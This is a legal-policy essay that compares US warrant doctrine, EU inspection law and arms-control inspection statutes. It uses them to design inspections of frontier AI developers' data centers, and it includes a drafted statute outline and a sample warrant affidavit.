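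On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal, which left about 1,200 lobstermen subject to tracking, according to AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. The refusal sets no precedent, so other appeals courts may still disagree with the First Circuit. The Fifth Circuit had already ruled against GPS trackers on charter fishing boats in 2023, holding that charter fishing was a separate industry from commercial fishing and was not closely regulated.

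The best argument against the Maine ruling is that the lobster trackers have no end date. The Cato Institute (2026), in a brief supporting Thompson, pointed out that a GPS warrant lasts at most 45 days under federal criminal rules and 60 days under Maine law. It seems odd that a substitute for a warrant should allow a longer search than any warrant could. Cato also warned that, on the First Circuit's reasoning, an agency that could justify any warrantless inspection could move on to continuous video. The Manhattan Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, another brief supporting Thompson, argued that *Burger* permits warrantless inspections but not warrantless surveillance.

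The First Circuit has the stronger argument on discretion but the weaker one on duration. An inspector can abuse the power to choose whom to visit, and fitting a device to every boat removes that choice. But a permanent record reveals habits that a single visit would not, including what Thompson does with his boat on his days off.

A court that accepted a power meter in a data center might well reject a more intrusive device. A meter that sends one number a minute is much like the tracker on a lobster boat. A camera pointed at the chips would also film the technicians, and a network tap could copy what passes between the chips, including customers' data. Those customers may have rights of their own. Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026) explains that in *Chatrie v. United States* the Supreme Court protected phone users' location records even though Google held them.

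Governments can also require companies to send in their records. New York City makes car services report the time, driver and location of every trip. Wheely, a car service that promises its customers more privacy, challenged the rules and lost in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). Judge Colleen McMahon found that the industry was closely regulated. She also held that, even if it were not, companies had precompliance review because they could challenge the rules in state court before paying any penalty.

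The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Wheely's appeal, calls the point about state court circular, because if the right to sue were enough to make the rules lawful, every such suit would fail. The Chamber says that review is supposed to let a company contest the scope of a particular demand, and that a rule demanding every record forever leaves a judge nothing to narrow. This is a strong objection. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. Its outcome will matter for any law that makes cloud providers report each customer's computing use every month, because such a law would work in much the same way.

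### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

AI development and cloud computing are almost certainly not "closely regulated" industries today. *Johnson* lists four factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether an industry is closely regulated: its history of warrantless inspections, how extensively it is regulated, the practice of other jurisdictions and the danger it poses to the public.

AI has no history of warrantless inspections. Data centers have operated for decades without them, and the Third Circuit, in a 2016 case that Hartz quotes, doubted that a government could create close regulation just by ordering inspections of a long-established industry. The government would answer that training frontier models is a new industry, as nuclear power once was. Courts would probably be receptive to this argument if the law covered only large training runs and not ordinary cloud computing. The charter-boat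 and kennel rulings both depended on defining the industry narrowly, and a narrow definition would help the government here. Waiting to regulate would not help, because Kansas got little credit for being new to kennel inspections when kennels themselves were not new.

Regulation of AI is growing but still has large gaps. Some state laws now require disclosures or audits from frontier developers, and they target the industry more precisely than the hotel rules in *Patel* did. But a developer needs no federal license to train a model, and a duty to hire an auditor gives a company no notice that officials may arrive unannounced. A federal licensing law could make up for the lack of a common practice among the states, since courts give weight to federal regimes as well as to those that most states share. However, Congress would have to impose substantive duties on training, because under *Patel*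 the inspection clause itself does not count as evidence that an industry is closely regulated.

A company would argue that a data center is not dangerous, because servers do not explode or collapse on anyone. Any harm from a model would come later, usually through misuse, so the company would compare the data center to a hotel where guests might commit crimes. A comparison with guns favors the government more. A rifle in a locked storeroom is also harmless, but the Court allowed inspections in *Biswell* largely to stop weapons from reaching the wrong buyers. Courts also give weight to Congress's findings. In *Dewey*, the Court presumed that quarrying was dangerous because Congress had included it in a law aimed at dangerous work.

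Even if a court decided that frontier training was closely regulated, the government would still have to pass the *Burger* test. Preventing catastrophic misuse of AI would surely count as a substantial interest, but it would be much harder to show that inspectors could not work with warrants.

The government's best argument for inspecting AI developers without a warrant is that computing leaves less evidence than mining does. A developer can stop a forbidden training run in seconds, delete the logs and move its files to another continent before a judge has read the warrant application. A gun dealer hiding illegal stock has to move it physically.

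The company replies that a judge can issue a warrant secretly and quickly, so the inspectors would still arrive unannounced. A single judge could also handle the warrants for the handful of frontier developers that would need checking, whereas the dissenters in *Patel* worried about the burden of obtaining warrants for the city's many hotels.

Unannounced inspections may also achieve less than the government hopes. If inspectors need 20 minutes to get through a data center's security gates, a company willing to cheat can stop the run before they get inside. If the chips keep records that nobody can alter, inspectors can read them just as well a day later. Surprise matters mainly when a company could erase its traces but would need hours to do it. That is a real possibility, but Congress would need evidence of it.

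A court could reasonably go either way on whether a licensed AI training industry was closely regulated. The company would have the stronger case that inspectors could get warrants for ordinary visits, but the government would have the stronger case that permanent sensors need to operate without them, because asking a judge to approve each reading would be impractical.

### Two ways to write the law

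A statute that relied on *Burger* might contain the following elements. The numbers are only illustrations.

1. Congress finds that training the largest models can endanger the public, and it cites evidence that companies could hide violations in the time it takes to get a warrant.
2. The law covers training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the parts of data centers where they take place. It does not cover cloud computing in general.
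3. Nobody may begin such a run without a federal license. Licensed companies must follow security rules, keep an inventory of chips and record every large job. The agency sends them the current rules each year.
4. Inspectors visit every licensed site four times a year, and return if they need to check that a company has corrected a violation. They may come unannounced, but only while a covered run is under way or staff are on duty.
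5. Inspectors may count chips, read power meters and examine job records and training logs. They may not copy model weights, read users' conversations or search unrelated offices.
6. Fixed sensors may record only the measurements listed in the law, at stated intervals. The agency deletes the data after a set period and must justify the sensors again every two years.
7. If a company refuses entry, inspectors may not force their way in. The agency can suspend the license and ask a federal court for an order, and the company can raise its objections there.
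8. Violations found on routine visits lead to civil penalties. Officials who want to search for evidence of a crime must get a criminal search warrant.

Most of this comes from the mine safety law, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Dewey* largely because it left inspectors so little discretion. Because inspectors may not force their way in, a company also gets a hearing about its trade secrets. The limits on sensors go further than the First Circuit required, because another court might give more weight to Cato's point about endless searches. The civil penalties are a precaution against Edison's reasoning in Texas.

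The statute would work less well against companies that hide. In *Burger*, the police could inspect the junkyard even though its owner had no license, so a developer could not avoid inspection by failing to apply for one. But unlike a junkyard, a warehouse full of chips cannot be recognized from the street. Inspectors who only suspected that a building housed an illegal training run would do better to ask a judge for a warrant.

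The safer version of the law would require an administrative warrant for every visit made without the company's consent. The agency would publish an inspection plan, which might include visiting every large site once a year and choosing others by lottery. When a site's turn came, the agency would apply to a federal judge for a warrant without telling the company. The judge would check that the plan selected that site and that the inspectors had asked only for the access they needed. A company would not be penalized for turning away inspectors who had no warrant, but it could not delete or move any records once they had arrived. The inspectors could wait at the door, as the officers in *Patel* could have guarded the hotel register. The company could be punished for refusing inspectors who had a warrant.

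For records held elsewhere, such as a cloud provider's monthly reports, the agency would issue a subpoena specifying the customer, the dates and the type of data. The provider would have perhaps ten days to object before a judge. That answers the Chamber's complaint in *Wheely*, because the judge could narrow a specific demand.

This version is less suited to sensors. A judge could approve them for a limited time and review what they had collected before renewing the warrant. If Congress applied the 45-day limit on GPS warrants to sensors, each data center would need about eight renewals a year. That is manageable with so few frontier developers, but a rival government might dislike a treaty that let American judges cut off its evidence at each renewal, about every six weeks.

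A law requiring warrants does not depend on whether AI is a closely regulated industry, and it delays inspectors by a few hours at most if a judge is on call. It is clearly the better choice for ordinary visits. Congress could also combine the two approaches by allowing warrantless visits and directing inspectors to get a warrant whenever a company refuses, as Kansas law already does for kennels.

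## Inspections of business premises in Europe, 1989 to 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order some inspections without a judge's approval. The company must let the officials in before it can challenge the inspection in court. In the United States, a judge usually has to approve an inspection before the government can punish a company for refusing it.

Two courts shaped Europe's rules on inspecting business premises. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints against the 46 states that are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects everyone's private life, home and correspondence. Authorities may interfere with these only if the law allows it and it is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as public safety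 or preventing crime.

### How Article 8 came to cover companies

In January 1987, Commission officials tried on three days to inspect Hoechst, a German chemical company that they suspected of fixing prices for plastics. Hoechst refused, calling the inspection an unlawful search. The Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ecus a day (the ecu was the euro's predecessor). A Frankfurt court at first refused to issue a search warrant because it had seen no facts to support the suspicion. It issued one on March 31, and the officials got in on April 2, ten weeks after their first attempt. The penalty came to 55,000 ecus in total.

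In *Hoechst AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), Hoechst argued that Commission officials needed a judge's warrant to inspect its premises. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the company. It held that the right to an inviolable home belonged to people and not to companies, because the member states differed too much in how far they protected business premises. But every member state protected companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention, so the court made this protection a principle of EU law. The court allowed officials to search for documents they could not identify in advance, since a right of entry would otherwise be of little use. If a company resisted, the officials needed help from the national authorities and had to follow national procedure, including any warrant requirement.

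The European Court of Human Rights soon took a broader view of the home. In *Case of Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), investigators had searched a lawyer's office to find out who had sent an insulting letter to a judge. The court held that "home" could include business premises, partly because people cannot always separate their work from their private lives. It added that states might have more freedom to interfere there than in a dwelling. It still found a violation, even though the investigators had a warrant. The warrant covered any document that revealed the writer's identity, and the investigators had looked through clients' files.

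Niemietz was an individual, but the European Court of Human Rights extended the protection to companies in *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002). French inspectors had raided 56 firms simultaneously in 1985 and seized several thousand documents in a search for collusion over public works contracts. The court accepted that simultaneous raids could be justified, because companies might otherwise hide evidence. But French law at the time let the officials alone decide the number, length and scope of inspections, and no judge had issued a warrant.

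Six months later, the Court of Justice adjusted its own position in *Roquette Frères SA v Directeur général de la concurrence* (2002). When the Commission asks a national judge to authorize force, the judge must check that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The Commission must explain its suspicion to the judge but need not hand over its evidence.

The European Court of Human Rights had still not settled whether review after an inspection could replace a warrant when it heard *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014). Czech officials had raided a bakery without a warrant in 2003, and its managers refused to open folders on employees' computers that they said were private. Mondaq's *Dawn raids under Czech law violate right to respect for private life* reports that the competition authority fined the company €11,500 for obstruction. The company challenged the fine in the Czech courts,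 but no judge effectively reviewed whether the raid had been necessary. The European court found a violation by four votes to three and awarded €5,000. The Czech authority responded by suspending its dawn raids, according to Wolters Kluwer's *No More Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic*.

Later rulings by the European Court of Human Rights addressed the safeguards that inspections need. In *Case of UAB Kesko Senukai Lithuania v. Lithuania* (2023), Lithuania lost because no court had reviewed how officials carried out an inspection in which they seized large amounts of documents. The Court added that Article 8 does not require later review in every case, but that it takes the availability of such review into account. In *Case of BRD* (2025), the Court accepted a Romanian competition inspection without a warrant because other safeguards were adequate. In *Case of Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and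 Others v. Italy* (2025), which concerned tax inspections, the Court ruled against Italy and told it to write specific rules on when officials may enter business premises, with safeguards and effective judicial review.

Article 8 therefore allows some business inspections without a warrant, but it requires a law that states when officials may enter, limits what they may do, and includes adequate safeguards against abuse. If no judge approves the inspection beforehand, the company will normally need a later hearing where a judge can review both the facts behind the inspection and its legality. The law should also provide for destroying copies that officials had no right to keep, because the lack of such rules counted against the Czech Republic.

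These protections also cover American developers with data centers in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Business and Human Rights* (2026) confirms that foreign companies can bring claims against member states. The EU has not joined the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar right that binds the Commission.

In July 2026 the Court of Justice applied that right to email. The law firm Schoenherr notes that even a purely work-related email counts as a protected communication. A national competition authority may still seize business emails without a court's prior approval if the law strictly limits its powers and provides effective review afterwards, according to the court's press release, *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026). *EU judges back antitrust enforcers’ seizure of emails* (Hirst, 2026) reported that the judges were less comfortable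 with searches of personal devices without prior approval.

### A dawn raid, step by step

The Commission's surprise competition inspections, known as *dawn raids*, follow Regulation 1/2003, which replaced the law at issue in *Hoechst*.

The Commission first adopts a decision, for which it must have reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. The decision must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, the start date, the penalties for refusing and the right to challenge the decision in court. The Commission consults the national competition authority but does not need a judge's approval. Officials then arrive unannounced, often at several companies on the same morning, and hand over the decision. The company may call its lawyers, but the officials need not wait long for them.

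The company must submit to the inspection. Officials may enter its business premises and vehicles, examine and copy its records in any medium, and ask staff to explain facts or documents. (Officials sometimes carry only a written authorization instead of a decision. A company may refuse that without penalty.)

If the company resists, the member state must help the Commission, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the proposed force is not arbitrary or excessive. The judge may ask the Commission for explanations but may not demand its file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. The Commission can get this approval in advance, which would have saved it much of the ten weeks it lost at Hoechst. It always needs a national judge's authorization before searching a manager's home.

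Officials now do most of their work on computers. They ask the company to block email accounts, disconnect machines and provide administrator access, and then run their own search software. In a case brought by the cable maker Nexans, the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that officials may also copy whole sets of data and finish the search in Brussels, with the company's lawyers present, if this makes the inspection more effective or less disruptive. They may keep only the relevant data.

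Legal privilege protects a company's correspondence with independent lawyers about its defense, provided the lawyers are qualified to practice in the European Economic Area. It does not cover advice from in-house lawyers, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), so an American developer's emails with its own legal department in California would have no protection. If the company and officials disagree about whether a document is privileged, officials can put it in a sealed envelope until the dispute is resolved.

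An inspection often lasts several days, so officials seal rooms and cabinets overnight with adhesive strips that show if anyone has opened them. Breaking a seal, hiding records or giving misleading answers can cost a company up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover. For each day a company continues to refuse, the Commission can add up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Fines have been well below those limits but much larger than the one Hoechst paid.

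| Company | Year of fine | What happened | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON Energie | 2008 | Broken seal on a room where officials had stored documents | €38 million |
| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux | 2011 | Broken seal on an office door | €8 million |
| Energetický a průmyslový holding and a related company | 2012 | Unblocked email account and diverted emails | €2.5 million |
| International Flavors & Fragrances | 2024 | Deleted WhatsApp messages | €15.9 million |

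E.ON suggested that a cleaning product might have damaged the seal, but the EU courts upheld the fine. The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had removed a document. A similar rule would be useful in a data center, where inspectors might find it easier to prove that someone opened a sealed server rack than to prove what they did inside.

### How far the stated purpose limits the search

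Like a warrant in the United States, the inspection decision tells the company what officials may look for. In 2011 the Commission inspected Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, on suspicion that it gave its own trains favorable electricity prices. Before the visit, the Commission also told its officials about a separate complaint concerning a subsidiary that ran freight terminals. The officials found documents about the subsidiary, and the Commission used them to order a second inspection and later a third.

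In *Deutsche Bahn AG and Others v Commission* (2015), the company argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that any such inspection needed a judge's prior approval. The court rejected that argument because the EU courts could fully review the decision afterwards. But it agreed that the officials had not found the terminal documents by chance. Officials may open a new inquiry if they happen to find signs of another infringement, but they may not use one inspection as cover for another. The court set aside the second and third decisions for violating the company's rights of defense, according to the law journal Eurojus.

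The Commission must also be able to support its suspicions with evidence. In 2017 it raided the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché, relying largely on interviews with 13 of their suppliers. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled part of the inspection decisions in 2020 because the evidence did not support one of the suspicions. In March 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the rest because the Commission had not properly recorded the interviews, so the Commission could no longer use the results of the inspections.

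LexisNexis' *EU competition dawn raids* (2025) describes another partial defeat for the Commission, over its inspection of the tire maker Michelin. The Commission still wins many of these cases, but the courts check each suspicion against the evidence the Commission had when it ordered the inspection.

These limits make dawn raids a poor model for routine inspections, because yearly visits to every large data center would not be based on suspicion. Dawn raids are much more like challenge inspections, which also start from a suspicion.

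### Nuclear inspectors with direct access

The Euratom Treaty is a better European precedent for routine visits. Six states signed it in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together, and it gives the Commission its own inspectors to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material from its declared use. Under Article 81, the inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need, including those of private operators. They do not have to suspect anyone of wrongdoing. The host state may send officials with them, as long as this does not delay the inspectors.

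If an operator refuses, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

Article 83 lets the Commission punish a company that breaks the rules. It can withdraw the company's nuclear material or place the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German fuel maker, under outside management after uranium had left its plant for the United States without the required declaration. The company challenged the decision in court and lost.

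An AI treaty could copy much of Euratom's inspection system. Developers and cloud providers would report chips and training runs, as nuclear operators report uranium, and inspectors would compare the reports with what they found. It would be harder to copy Euratom's common court, whose orders bind companies in member states, because the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept one. Even Euratom, an unusually strong treaty, excludes certain materials for defense.

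### Review before and review after

Many European countries require a judge's approval before officials use force, and the United States allows some warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries, so the two systems differ less than they first appear to. The main difference is what happens when a company peacefully refuses entry. Under *Patel*, an American company can generally go to a judge before it is punished. In Europe, Hoechst paid a penalty for every day of its refusal from February 6, even though its challenge was still pending. It asked the Court of Justice to suspend the inspection order, but the court's president turned it down in late March.

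The Commission had argued that this chance to seek a suspension protected companies as well as a warrant would. That is hard to accept when the officials have already arrived. But review after an inspection has advantages. The Commission can act without first persuading a judge, and the court can consider what the officials did, which a judge issuing a warrant can only predict.

The weakness of the European approach is that a court cannot undo all the harm a wrongful inspection causes. A court can bar the Commission from using price lists that officials wrongly copied, but it cannot recover model weights if someone steals the officials' copy. The approach therefore suits chip counts and job records well, but the law should require a judge's approval before anyone copies weights, even in Europe.

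### The rented hall in Frankfurt

Suppose the rented data hall is in Frankfurt, and the EU has given AI inspectors the same powers that competition officials have under Regulation 1/2003. (The AI Act gives the Commission separate powers over AI models.) The inspectors suspect that the developer ran an undeclared training run between January and March.

A decision addressed to the cloud provider would let inspectors copy its chip inventory, power readings, customer contracts and job records for those months. It would give them much weaker grounds for opening the developer's files, which are not the provider's own business records and which the provider may be unable to decrypt. The Commission would do better to address a second decision to the developer and inspect its offices the same morning. It could then demand the training logs, the code and the passwords needed to read them.

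Trade secrets are not a valid reason to refuse. The Commission must keep them confidential, and Regulation 1/2003 lets it use what it collects only for the purpose of the inspection, with limited exceptions. An AI law with the same rule would have to expressly allow inspectors to share records with an international body. Model weights are business records in the broadest sense, but inspectors could hardly justify copying them to establish how much computing power a training run had used, since the logs would show that. Users' conversations would also be largely irrelevant, and EU data protection law would further restrict their use.

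The stated purpose would also limit what the inspectors could look for inside the hall. If they noticed smuggled chips while counting the declared ones, they could report the smuggled chips and open a new case. But if their superiors had told them beforehand to look out for smuggled chips, the developer could make the same argument that worked for Deutsche Bahn.

Many of the records would probably be stored outside Frankfurt. A 2019 EU directive requires member states to let their competition authorities access any information "accessible to the entity" under inspection, which covers files on a distant server that staff can open from their desks. Regulation 1/2003 does not contain those words, but the Commission takes a similar view in its guidance on inspections, which includes cloud services in the search.

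In April 2024 Commission officials inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under a law on foreign subsidies with similar inspection powers. They asked for employees' mailboxes stored on servers in China. Nuctech replied that handing them over could break Chinese law. The President of the General Court refused to suspend the demand in August 2024, and Nuctech lost its appeal in March 2025. Both rulings were provisional, but they suggest that a company cannot withhold files from a European inspection simply by storing them abroad.

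Inspectors' access to training logs from the Frankfurt hall would depend largely on who can log in. A technician employed by the cloud provider may be unable to open logs that the developer stores in another country, while the developer's engineers may be able to open them from any laptop. The inspectors should therefore go to the engineers' office first and ask the developer to preserve the logs before anyone there can disconnect the account.

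## Warrants and consent in US arms control statutes, 1996 to 2026

The American preference for judicial review before an inspection created a problem for lawyers working on the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a judge could refuse to allow an inspection, which might put the United States in breach of the treaty.

*Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (1992), a Defense Nuclear Agency study by Stockton, Barry Kellman and Edward Tanzman, proposed keeping judges out of most inspections. Congress would regulate chemical plants so closely that inspectors would need no warrant for routine visits to the more sensitive ones. The study also opposed requiring warrants for challenge inspections of declared plants, because a judge might refuse to issue one.

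### The dispute before ratification

The Clinton administration's first bill to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, introduced in May 1996, allowed officials to seek warrants but did not require them to. That September, Richard Shiffrin of the Justice Department defended the plan before a Senate subcommittee. In his testimony, *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), he said that inspectors would enter only with consent or a warrant, except in an emergency.

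Shiffrin expected most companies to consent, since the chemical industry supported the treaty. If a declared plant refused a routine inspection, the government would ask for an administrative warrant. The international inspectorate would choose plants by neutral criteria, and most plants would face at most two routine visits a year. Companies would also know from their own declarations that inspectors might come.

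He would have treated a challenge inspection of a declared plant the same way. An undeclared site, however, probably lay outside the closely regulated chemical industry, so officials might need a criminal search warrant to enter it. If they lacked the evidence for one, the inspection might not go ahead.

Law professor John Yoo, whose objection to foreign inspectors Congress later had to answer, testified on the same bill. In the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997), an abridged version of that testimony, he complained that no enforceable criteria limited the inspectorate's choice of sites. The inspectorate did not have to explain its choices and would make some at random. Yoo divided the *Burger* test for warrantless inspections into five parts, and according to Pilon he concluded that the treaty's inspections failed three, including the requirement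 that the law provide an adequate substitute for a warrant.

Yoo was right that the bill gave American courts no standard for reviewing the choice of site. His objection to random selection is weaker, because a lottery prevents inspectors from singling out a company they dislike, which is much of what the Supreme Court wanted when it limited inspectors' discretion. His argument also matters much less if every contested visit needs approval from a judge who is free to refuse, as he recommended.

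Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, attacked a later version of the bill, introduced in the Senate in April 1997. Under the treaty, a foreign government could demand a challenge inspection of almost any building in the United States, including a private home. Under the bill, judges had to issue a warrant if officials swore that the treaty was in force, that the site was open to that type of inspection, that they had followed the procedures and that the visit would be reasonable. Officials did not have to offer evidence of a violation. The bill also barred courts from issuing injunctions against inspections and set fines of up to $50,000 a day for refusing entry.

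Their objection to that bill was sound, because a challenge inspection begins with an accusation against a particular site. But the Senate had already agreed to a stricter rule when it approved the treaty on April 24, 1997. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, credited the compromise to Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms. On April 25, President Clinton's *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) certified that officials would get a criminal search warrant for every challenge inspection a company refused, and an administrative warrant for every routine inspection refused at a declared facility.

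### The 1998 statute, clause by clause

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, almost 18 months after the treaty took effect. The Act's inspection rules are in Title 22 of the U.S. Code (Foreign Relations and Intercourse).

**Notice.** The government must give written notice to the owner of the site and to its "operator, occupant, or agent in charge". For a routine inspection, it must do so within six hours of hearing from the international inspectorate, or as soon as possible after that. The notice names the inspectors and explains how they chose the site. Before a challenge inspection, it also includes the accusing state's evidence or reasons. In the rented data hall, notifying the landlord as owner and the cloud provider as operator would seem to be enough, so the AI developer might receive no notice of its own.

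**Escorts.** An FBI agent accompanies inspectors on each visit, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Officials from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies are not allowed to join, presumably because companies would be less willing to admit inspectors accompanied by other regulators.

Inspectors may examine anything on the premises relevant to compliance, including records and equipment. Unless the treaty requires it, they may not examine data on finances, pricing, sales (other than shipments), personnel, research, or patents, or the records a plant keeps for environmental and safety regulators. The company decides who takes any chemical sample, and no sample may leave the country for analysis.

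A company can refuse consent without giving a reason. Officials can then apply to a judge for a warrant, normally without the company present.

**The administrative warrant.** To get a warrant to inspect a plant that has refused a routine visit, an official must submit a sworn statement (affidavit). It must show that the treaty is in force for the United States and that the plant must report data and is subject to routine inspection. It also states the purpose of the visit, the items and areas to be searched, and the earliest start and latest end times. The visit may not last longer than the treaty allows unless the plant agrees.

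The affidavit must also explain how the inspectors chose the plant. The selection rules depend on what the plant makes. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules, from substances that have been used as weapons or pose a high risk of such use (Schedule 1) to toxic chemicals that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). For Schedule 1 plants, the intensity and timing of inspections must match the risk. For Schedule 2 plants, the inspectors must have considered the chemical, the site and the results of earlier visits. They must choose Schedule 3 plants at random, weighted by geography and by what they know about each site.

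**Caps.** Outside Schedule 1, the affidavit must show that the plant has had no more than one routine inspection that calendar year, so a warrant can authorize a second. For Schedule 3 plants and plants making unscheduled organic chemicals, officials also cannot get a warrant if the inspection would bring the year's combined national total above 20. Yoo's *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* cites a congressional estimate of more than 10,000 sites making unscheduled organic chemicals alone, so inspecting each one once at that rate would take more than 500 years.

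Under the U.S. Code, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant if the affidavit shows all of this. The judge checks whether the plant meets the conditions but does not decide whether the inspection is worth doing.

If a company refuses a challenge inspection, officials must get a criminal search warrant by showing probable cause to believe that someone has violated or is violating the statute. They must also tell the judge what the accusing state said and which areas, records and samples the inspectors want.

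It is an offence to willfully refuse, disrupt or delay an inspection that the statute authorizes. Because a company has a right to withhold consent, the offence can sensibly apply only after the company has consented or a judge has issued a warrant. The 1997 bill did not require the refusal to be willful. It also contained a ban on injunctions, which the enacted section on warrants omits. Congress has not amended that section since.

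### Where Congress was stricter than the Justice Department

Shiffrin had expected administrative warrants to cover challenge inspections of declared plants, but the 1998 statute requires a criminal search warrant whenever a company refuses a challenge inspection, even at a declared site. Shiffrin had also reserved the government's right to enter without a warrant in an emergency, but the statute's section on warrants has no emergency exception.

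Oddly, the stricter rule means that officials need probable cause to inspect a declared Schedule 3 plant that a foreign government accuses of making nerve gas, even though they could get a warrant for the same plant without suspecting it of anything if a lottery had selected it. They could not easily avoid this by describing the inspection as routine, because they would have to swear that the inspectors had chosen the plant at random.

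The rule still makes sense because a challenge inspection could lead to a prosecution, and the accuser may be a rival state with an interest in seeing inside the facility. But Hersey and Ventura doubted that an accusing state would supply enough specific evidence to satisfy an American judge. A state may be especially reluctant to share evidence that comes from spies or intercepted messages.

### The Convention's constitutional-obligations clause

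The Convention's negotiators foresaw that a country's constitution might prevent an inspection. In a challenge inspection, the inspected state must allow the greatest degree of access, "taking into account any constitutional obligations it may have" on property rights or searches and seizures. The state may not use this clause to hide forbidden activity, and if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

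Because of this, the Justice Department thought that the United States would "remain in full compliance" with the treaty even if no judge would issue a warrant and the inspection did not take place. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, one of the Senate's conditions for approving the treaty also states that nothing in the treaty requires action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States".

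Hersey and Ventura thought using the clause would be politically disastrous. They argued that if Iran turned away inspectors to protect a factory owner's rights, the United States would assume Iran was hiding something, and that other countries would assume the same of the United States if it did so. They also doubted that a government could clear up a suspicion by other means, since it would have little to offer except its word. Yoo found it unclear how the clause would work at all.

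The Justice Department was probably right about the law, and Hersey and Ventura were right about how other governments would react. But Hersey and Ventura were too pessimistic about the other evidence a government could offer, such as shipping records or samples taken outside the fence. In an AI case, it could offer electricity readings from the local utility and the chip maker's sales records. These would not rule out a violation at a data center, but they might show that it was too small for the suspected training run.

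The treaty's timetable gives American officials a fair chance to get a warrant. The inspected country has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them inside the site, although they start collecting data at its perimeter and exits before then. A judge should be able to read an application in that time, but a developer could also easily delete its training logs. The draft superintelligence treaty allows only 24 hours, so officials would need to arrange for a judge in advance.

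The clause appears among the rules for challenge inspections, so it is less clear that it would help if a judge refused a warrant for a routine inspection. An AI treaty should contain a similar clause that covers both kinds of inspection.

### The 2006 nuclear statute

In December 2006 Congress passed a similar law for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about a country's civilian nuclear work and lets it visit more places. The protocol calls these visits *complementary access*.

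Much of the statute follows the 1998 model, including an almost identical list of excluded data. Officials give written notice and ask for consent, which the company may withhold for any reason or none. If it refuses, they apply for an administrative warrant with a sworn statement of the purpose, places, items and times.

The main change is that officials acting on a suspicion do not have to seek the criminal search warrant that a contested challenge inspection would require under the 1998 law. Under the U.S. Code, officials can justify the choice of site by showing either that it came from "a reasonable general administrative plan based upon specific neutral criteria" or that there is probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that the information reported about a location is wrong or incomplete and that evidence of this is on the site.

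The 2006 law also leaves out the numerical caps and allows some entries without consent or a warrant. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice or less. Officials may then enter without a warrant, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment", which leaves the courts to decide when such entry is constitutional.

A company that willfully obstructs an authorized visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, after a chance to request a hearing. A frontier developer that obstructed visits every day for a year would pay at most about $9 million, which is less than the price of 300 advanced chips at the 2025 figure in the draft superintelligence treaty. A court could add contempt penalties if the developer defied a warrant, but an AI statute would still need a much larger fine.

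### An affidavit for an AI data center

Suppose an AI treaty is in force, and Congress has copied the administrative warrant from the 1998 chemical weapons statute. A cloud provider has declared a data center with 40,000 advanced chips. The international inspectorate selects the data center for a routine visit in July, and the site manager refuses consent. A federal official then drafts a warrant affidavit with the same eight elements that the 1998 statute requires. The figures in this example are invented.

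| Element | What the official would swear | Could an official write this today? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The AI treaty is in force for the United States | No, there is no treaty |
| Covered site | The provider must report the site's chips and large jobs, and the site is open to routine inspection | No, no statute requires reports for a treaty inspection |
| Purpose | To check that the chips and jobs match the declaration for April to June | No, there is no declaration to check |
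| Items and areas | Chip inventory, power readings and job records for two named halls; no model weights or user conversations | Yes |
| Caps | The site has had no more than one routine inspection this year | No, nobody has agreed on a cap |
| Selection | The inspectorate drew the site at random, with higher odds for larger clusters | No, there is no list of sites or method of selection |
| Dates and times | July 14 to 16, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | Yes |
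| Duration | No longer than the treaty's limit of three days | No, nobody has agreed on a limit |

Negotiators could settle the cap and the time limit quickly. The national limit of 20 visits would be a poor model for AI because a few large sites matter far more than thousands of small ones. A limit for each site would make more sense.

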